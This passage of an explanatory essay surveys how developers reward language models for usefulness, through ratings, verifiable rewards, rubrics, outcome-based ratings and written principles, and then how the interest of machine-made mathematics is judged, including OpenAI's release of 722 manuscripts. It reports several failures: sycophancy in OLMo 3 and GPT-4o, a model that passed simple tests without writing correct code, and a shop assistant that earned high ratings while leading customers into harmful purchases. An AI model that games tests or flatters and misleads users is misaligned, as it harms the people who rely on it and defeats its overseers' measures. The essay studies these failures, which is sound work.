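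The two scales also overlap. To get full marks for correctness in HelpSteer2, an answer must have "no necessary details missing", and a rater can't judge which details are necessary without some idea of what the user needs. Raters also agree about as much on helpfulness as on correctness. According to *Poolwise* (2026), the reliability of a single rater, compared with the others, was 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness. Raters who all missed the same error would agree with each other, so even perfect reliability would not show that they were right, and the helpfulness score would still be the rater's impression of what would help somebody else.

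### Checkable answers and written rubrics

When a program can check whether an answer is true, developers can avoid asking people. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model gets 1 point if its answer matches a known solution or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise, so a flattering tone earns nothing. A machine-checked proof is an especially strict test of this kind. But *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method depends on a verifiable right answer, which most requests for advice don't have.

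The check also has to cover what matters. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was checkable, since a program either passed the two simple tests or failed them, but the model learned to pass them without writing more correct programs. Training on checkable answers also doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training, and 94% after further training with verifiable rewards.

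For requests without a single right answer, developers can write a *rubric*, which is a list of things a good answer should do. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that adds up the criteria, each with its own weight, and treats a checkable answer as a rubric with only one criterion. A rubric for Anna's question might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Pleasing answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
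| Gives the deadline as 30 September | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains what happens if she misses it | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her whom to contact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out unrelated rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 6 |

The rubric favours the right answer and also shows that explaining the consequences of missing the deadline would improve it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is correct.

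In this method, whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as useful. A pension adviser could probably write a good rubric for most customers, but it would cover only what she thought of beforehand. Suppose Anna mentions that she is about to change jobs, and her new employer's scheme would offer better terms. Pointing this out might help her most, but it would earn the answer no extra points. Similarly, the value of information couldn't be calculated for news about a bus that nobody had put in the model. Some developers generate a separate rubric for each request, which helps, but the program that writes the rubric then has to work out what matters to Anna.

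### Ratings after the consequences

Raters could judge usefulness better if they saw what happened after someone followed the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which came before their work on misleading talk, tested this in the simulated shop. In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to predict whether advice will turn out well, so a model can earn a higher rating by making the rater too optimistic. In RLHS, a simulated customer first decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates what the customer discovers about the purchase. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome.

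The researchers measured the real benefit to a customer, U, as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature.
- Otherwise, U = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid.

For example, a customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 gets 0.8. After training, 200 people tried one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. They rated the service from 1 to 5 when they made their decision and again after they learned whether their purchase had the required feature:

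| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (U) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two models received almost the same immediate ratings, although one helped people and the other harmed them. The first model's average was negative, which means that its customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. We can't usually observe how people would have done without advice, and the experimenters could make the comparison only because they had fixed the value of buying nothing.

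The second model also did better on tests outside the shop. Its average score for avoiding invented information was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings. So rewarding good outcomes in one setting may encourage truthfulness in others.

Usefulness is much easier to define in the shop than usual, because each customer has a stated requirement and a single purchase shows whether it was met. Anna, by contrast, might not know for twenty years whether she was right to transfer her pension, and by then her goals may have changed. A simulator would have to predict her finances, her health and what she will come to value. If the simulator leaves out something important, an evaluator who sees the simulated outcome will miss it too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated processes with several stages will need more adaptable simulations.

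### Written principles

A developer can also write principles for how an assistant should behave and have a language model apply them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model uses such principles to judge and revise answers. Developers train a reward model on its judgements, then use the reward model to train the assistant. The method requires fewer human ratings, and anyone can read the principles and object to them.

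Sharma and colleagues tested a small change of this kind by adding a user's request for truthful answers to the conversations they showed the Claude 2 reward model. The model then chose sycophantic answers less often, but still did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. A written request can change which quality a model favours, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

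When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its public document of principles, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model with goals clearly different from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without good tests of whether a model followed them.

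The principles reflect their writers' idea of usefulness, and the model has to fill in what they leave out. Like Grice's "Be relevant", a principle such as "be helpful" is easy to accept but doesn't specify which fact Anna needs. The model interprets the principle using what it learned in training, including from text and ratings by people who had to make the same judgement without a formula.

### How much already works

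Despite these problems, the approach has been successful. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from their trained model to those from GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few people.

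Truthfulness also improved. The trained models gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a document, they invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In the mushroom game, the version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF was more truthful and more helpful than the original. We should expect this when raters can recognise errors, since a false answer is usually less useful.

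People clearly find models trained this way worth using. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week by spring 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Developers achieved this without first solving the relevance problem. For many requests, such as rewriting a paragraph or finding a bug in a short program, users know roughly what they want and can soon tell whether they have it. In these cases, their ratings are probably a good measure of usefulness, and a better theory might add little.

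This evidence is much weaker for requests where the user can't judge the answer. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human judgements, even though they were experienced and had an incentive to catch errors. The same problem arises when someone asks about a medical symptom or a contract because she doesn't understand it. Hiring experts to rate the answers would help with the facts, but an expert may still not know the person's circumstances.

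Long-run benefit is also largely untested in these studies. A preference for one answer over another doesn't show whether the person later made a better decision, learned less because the model did the work, or would have done just as well with a search engine. To find out, researchers could randomly assign different assistants to people facing a real decision, then follow them for a year. Companies already compare models on random groups of users, but the measures OpenAI lists for such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These don't show whether an answer helped someone do what they needed to do, such as meet a deadline.

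## Truth and interest in machine-made mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to check answers without ratings, so developers often use it when they reward models for checkable answers. A program can now check a research-level proof one step at a time. The remaining question is which truths are worth proving, and researchers have been trying for fifty years to write a program that can answer it.

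### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a mathematician writes each definition, theorem and proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Readers need to trust only the kernel, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it.

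Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The new statement is true and easy to prove, so Lean accepts the proof, although it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. But reading statements is much quicker than reading proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release with an index of twelve main results, so a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

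Lean also accepts theorems that nobody wants, such as 1 < 2, 1 < 3, and so on indefinitely. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, argues that pure mathematicians want a small conceptual framework from which they could rebuild existing mathematics, and that a theorem is interesting if it belongs in that framework. Scientists who use mathematics care instead about what a theorem lets them model or calculate.

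### Rules written by hand

In 1976 Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored elementary set theory and number theory. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 hand-written rules in AM. The rules scored how promising each concept was and suggested what to do with it, such as generalising it if it had very few examples. AM started from simple ideas about sets and reached numbers, multiplication and primes. Lenat himself judged which findings were interesting, and he had known the mathematics before he wrote the rules.

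Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected in 1984 that Lenat's published account of AM didn't match the program closely enough to show what its rules had achieved. In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success partly to Lisp, the language in which it stored its concepts as short programs. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics.

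HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, combined a few rules for building concepts with numerical measures of how interesting the concepts were. Here are two of the measures, in the form that Tsoukalas and colleagues used:

applicability = known examples / (known examples + known non-examples)

comprehensibility = 1 / number of steps needed to build the concept

Suppose a program knows the numbers from 1 to 20. It can build "prime" in three steps, by going from multiplication to "divides", then to "how many divisors a number has", and then to "has exactly two divisors". Eight of the 20 numbers are prime. We can compare this with two simpler concepts:

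| Concept | Steps | Comprehensibility | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Even | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal to itself | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The concept of a number that equals itself scores best on both measures, so they clearly can't be what mathematicians mean by "interesting". The measures are still useful, because a program that ignored simplicity would soon be overwhelmed by hugely complicated definitions.

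HR did come up with some concepts that people liked. The best known is the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of divisors it has. For instance, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton submitted the sequence to an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, which accepted it, so people again made the final judgement. Two mathematicians had already described the same numbers a few years earlier.

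### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure that needs no human judge. In his theory, something is interesting to a learner if she is discovering a pattern in it, so that she can describe what she has seen more briefly than before:

interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a pupil has a list of a hundred sums: 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on. Storing them separately might take 1,000 bits. Then she notices that every sum is a square (1, 4, 9 and so on) and can store the rule in 50 bits. The list's score is the 950 bits she saves. A list of coin tosses scores 0 because no rule makes it shorter. The list of squares will also score 0 if she sees it again tomorrow, because she already knows the rule.

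This explains why noise and familiar information are boring. But Schmidhuber meant it as a general theory of curiosity, in art as well as science, and a learner can make progress on things that lead to nothing further. Someone could give the pupil an endless supply of secret codes, each with a new rule, and every code would score well as she cracked it. The score also belongs to one learner at one time, so her teacher can't use it to choose theorems for a textbook. Gangloff notes that nobody had compared such measures with the results mathematicians single out.

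### Letting a program learn the measure

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of interest instead of writing one. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program creates definitions and conjectures from simple rules and a theorem prover tests the conjectures. A language model wrote short programs that scored how interesting each new concept was. The researchers ran these programs, kept the ones that worked best, and had the model write variations on them. One version of this method, which they called EvoAbstract, also saves useful pieces of code for reuse, unlike the simpler version, FunSearch.

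To decide what "worked best" meant, they took 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook on number theory. A scoring program earned one point for each of these that it led FERMAT to find in 60 seconds. They made a similar list of 67 items for a number system with only 27 elements, called a finite field. The table gives the average number found:

| How FERMAT chose concepts | Number theory, starting from zero and counting | Number theory, starting from arithmetic | Finite field |
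|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The learned measures did much better than the hand-written ones, especially when FERMAT started with some arithmetic. In that case it found powers and primes, but few of the textbook's conjectures. However, the comparison is biased toward the learned measures, because the researchers selected them for finding items on the same lists used for the final scores. Even the best results covered only about 13% of the number theory list and 17% of the finite field list. The learned measures also gave too much weight to equality, which filled the theory with empty statements, much as the two HR measures would.

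The textbook's contents effectively defined what counted as interesting. FERMAT gets a point for rediscovering something in the book and nothing for anything else, so a new concept better than all 180 would score 0. This scoring is fine for testing whether a program can repeat the early history of number theory, but it doesn't show that the program could recognise the next good idea.

### Whether people and models agree

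If interest is hard to define, a developer could ask a language model to judge it. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models with two groups of people, neither made up of research mathematicians: 63 people recruited online who had studied some mathematics at college, and 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

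The online participants each thought about ten problems for at least a minute and rated how interesting they were from 0 to 100. The researchers measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one group's average ratings that another group's averages account for. R² was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87) between two random halves of the participants, and ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between the participants and the models. Some models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did. But the set had only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", which probably made agreement easier.

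The models seemed less human in other ways. People often found a problem hard but dull, or easy but interesting, and R² between a person's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For ten of the twelve models it was above 0.8, so they may have been judging interest mostly by difficulty. Answers also varied more between people than between repeated runs of most of the models. The Olympiad contestants most often called a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, but they varied a lot in how much importance they gave to each reason, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

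Agreement was also much worse on problems that language models had written. Even the best model's ratings of these problems had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings (an R² of about 0.11), which could be chance. This matters for machine-made mathematics, where a model has to judge statements that no person would have written.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly written by a model it had not released. IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

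Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and another 14 had needed repairs. No journal had reviewed the collection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

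A Lean proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Anders Hansen and his colleagues showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it is true is not reading the argument that Lean checked.

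None of these checks measures importance. Leech and colleagues report that the release apparently solves 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking. Mathematicians' judgements vary widely from paper to paper.

The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis implies that none of these zeros has a real part above 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros with a real part above any fixed value below 1, and the model proved that there are none above 7/8. This means the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would give roughly x^(1/2). The result has a Lean proof, and its statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for mistranslation. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich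 said that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest award in mathematics (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Leech and colleagues also call the result unprecedented if true, but rate its practical value as none. Both judgments seem right, because they concern different purposes.

Other papers impressed people with their ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called two of the solutions "deeply creative" because they used a trick of his on problems that had nothing in common. But Roland Bauerschmidt told reporters that some of the texts were "AI garbage". ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that,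 as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He was already interested in the problem and wanted to understand why the answer was correct, but Lean could have verified at most that it was.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it chose the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company had thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had generated these questions itself, as well as the answers. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this.

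The number theorist Frank Calegari has since proposed that authors should have to explain why a result is interesting and how it fits into the field. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that he expects choosing good problems to become more important than producing proofs. OpenAI had arranged something similar for an earlier result about distances between points in the plane. Its *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper on its background and significance. Doing the same for 372 problems would be an enormous job.

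### Waiting to see what gets used

Most of these judgements date from the first weeks after the release and concern a few famous problems. Perhaps nobody can judge the other results until other mathematicians have tried to use them. The mathematicians who first studied how to break numbers into primes were not thinking of encryption, though much of it now depends on prime factorisation.

Gangloff's study gives some reason to think that experts don't have to wait to see which results get used. It covered about 4,200 papers in which later authors had cited some of the numbered results but not others. Given one cited and one uncited result from the same paper, you can guess which one was cited by checking whether the original authors stated it in their introduction and whether they called it a theorem, a lemma or something else. The guess is right for about 62.5% of pairs, compared with 50%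 by chance. So authors have some idea of what others will need, though they are wrong fairly often. Their choices may also partly cause the citations, since more people read an introduction than the later lemmas.

Gangloff also examined Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, to see which theorems its contributors had named, listed as main results or put on lists of important theorems. A formula that used only information available as soon as a theorem was proved ranked one of these theorems above another from the same field in 78% to 83% of pairs. It gave higher scores to theorems with long proofs and short statements, especially if the proofs built on a long chain of earlier results from several fields. A language model given only the statements ranked 76% to 81% of pairs correctly. Adding how often later proofs used the theorem didn't improve the formula.

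This suggests that mathematicians usually judge a theorem by its content rather than its later use, but it doesn't show that their judgements are right. The formula is also bad at telling real theorems from dull variations on them, which an automated mathematician would constantly have to do. When Gangloff mixed the two and removed clues from the surrounding text, the formula put the real theorem first in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice.

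Definitions fit the opposite view better. Later use picked out Mathlib's main definitions in 68% of pairs, while the same kind of formula did so in only 61%. This makes sense because a definition proves nothing by itself and is worth having only if people can use it. A program that invents concepts, as AM and HR did, may therefore have to keep many of them until it is clear which ones help.

Researchers could test the experts directly by asking mathematicians to rate all 372 of OpenAI's results now, before most of them have been used, and comparing the ratings with what other people build on over the next ten years. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release already cite the zeta result. But the same model wrote those papers, so it would be better to count only papers that people chose to write.
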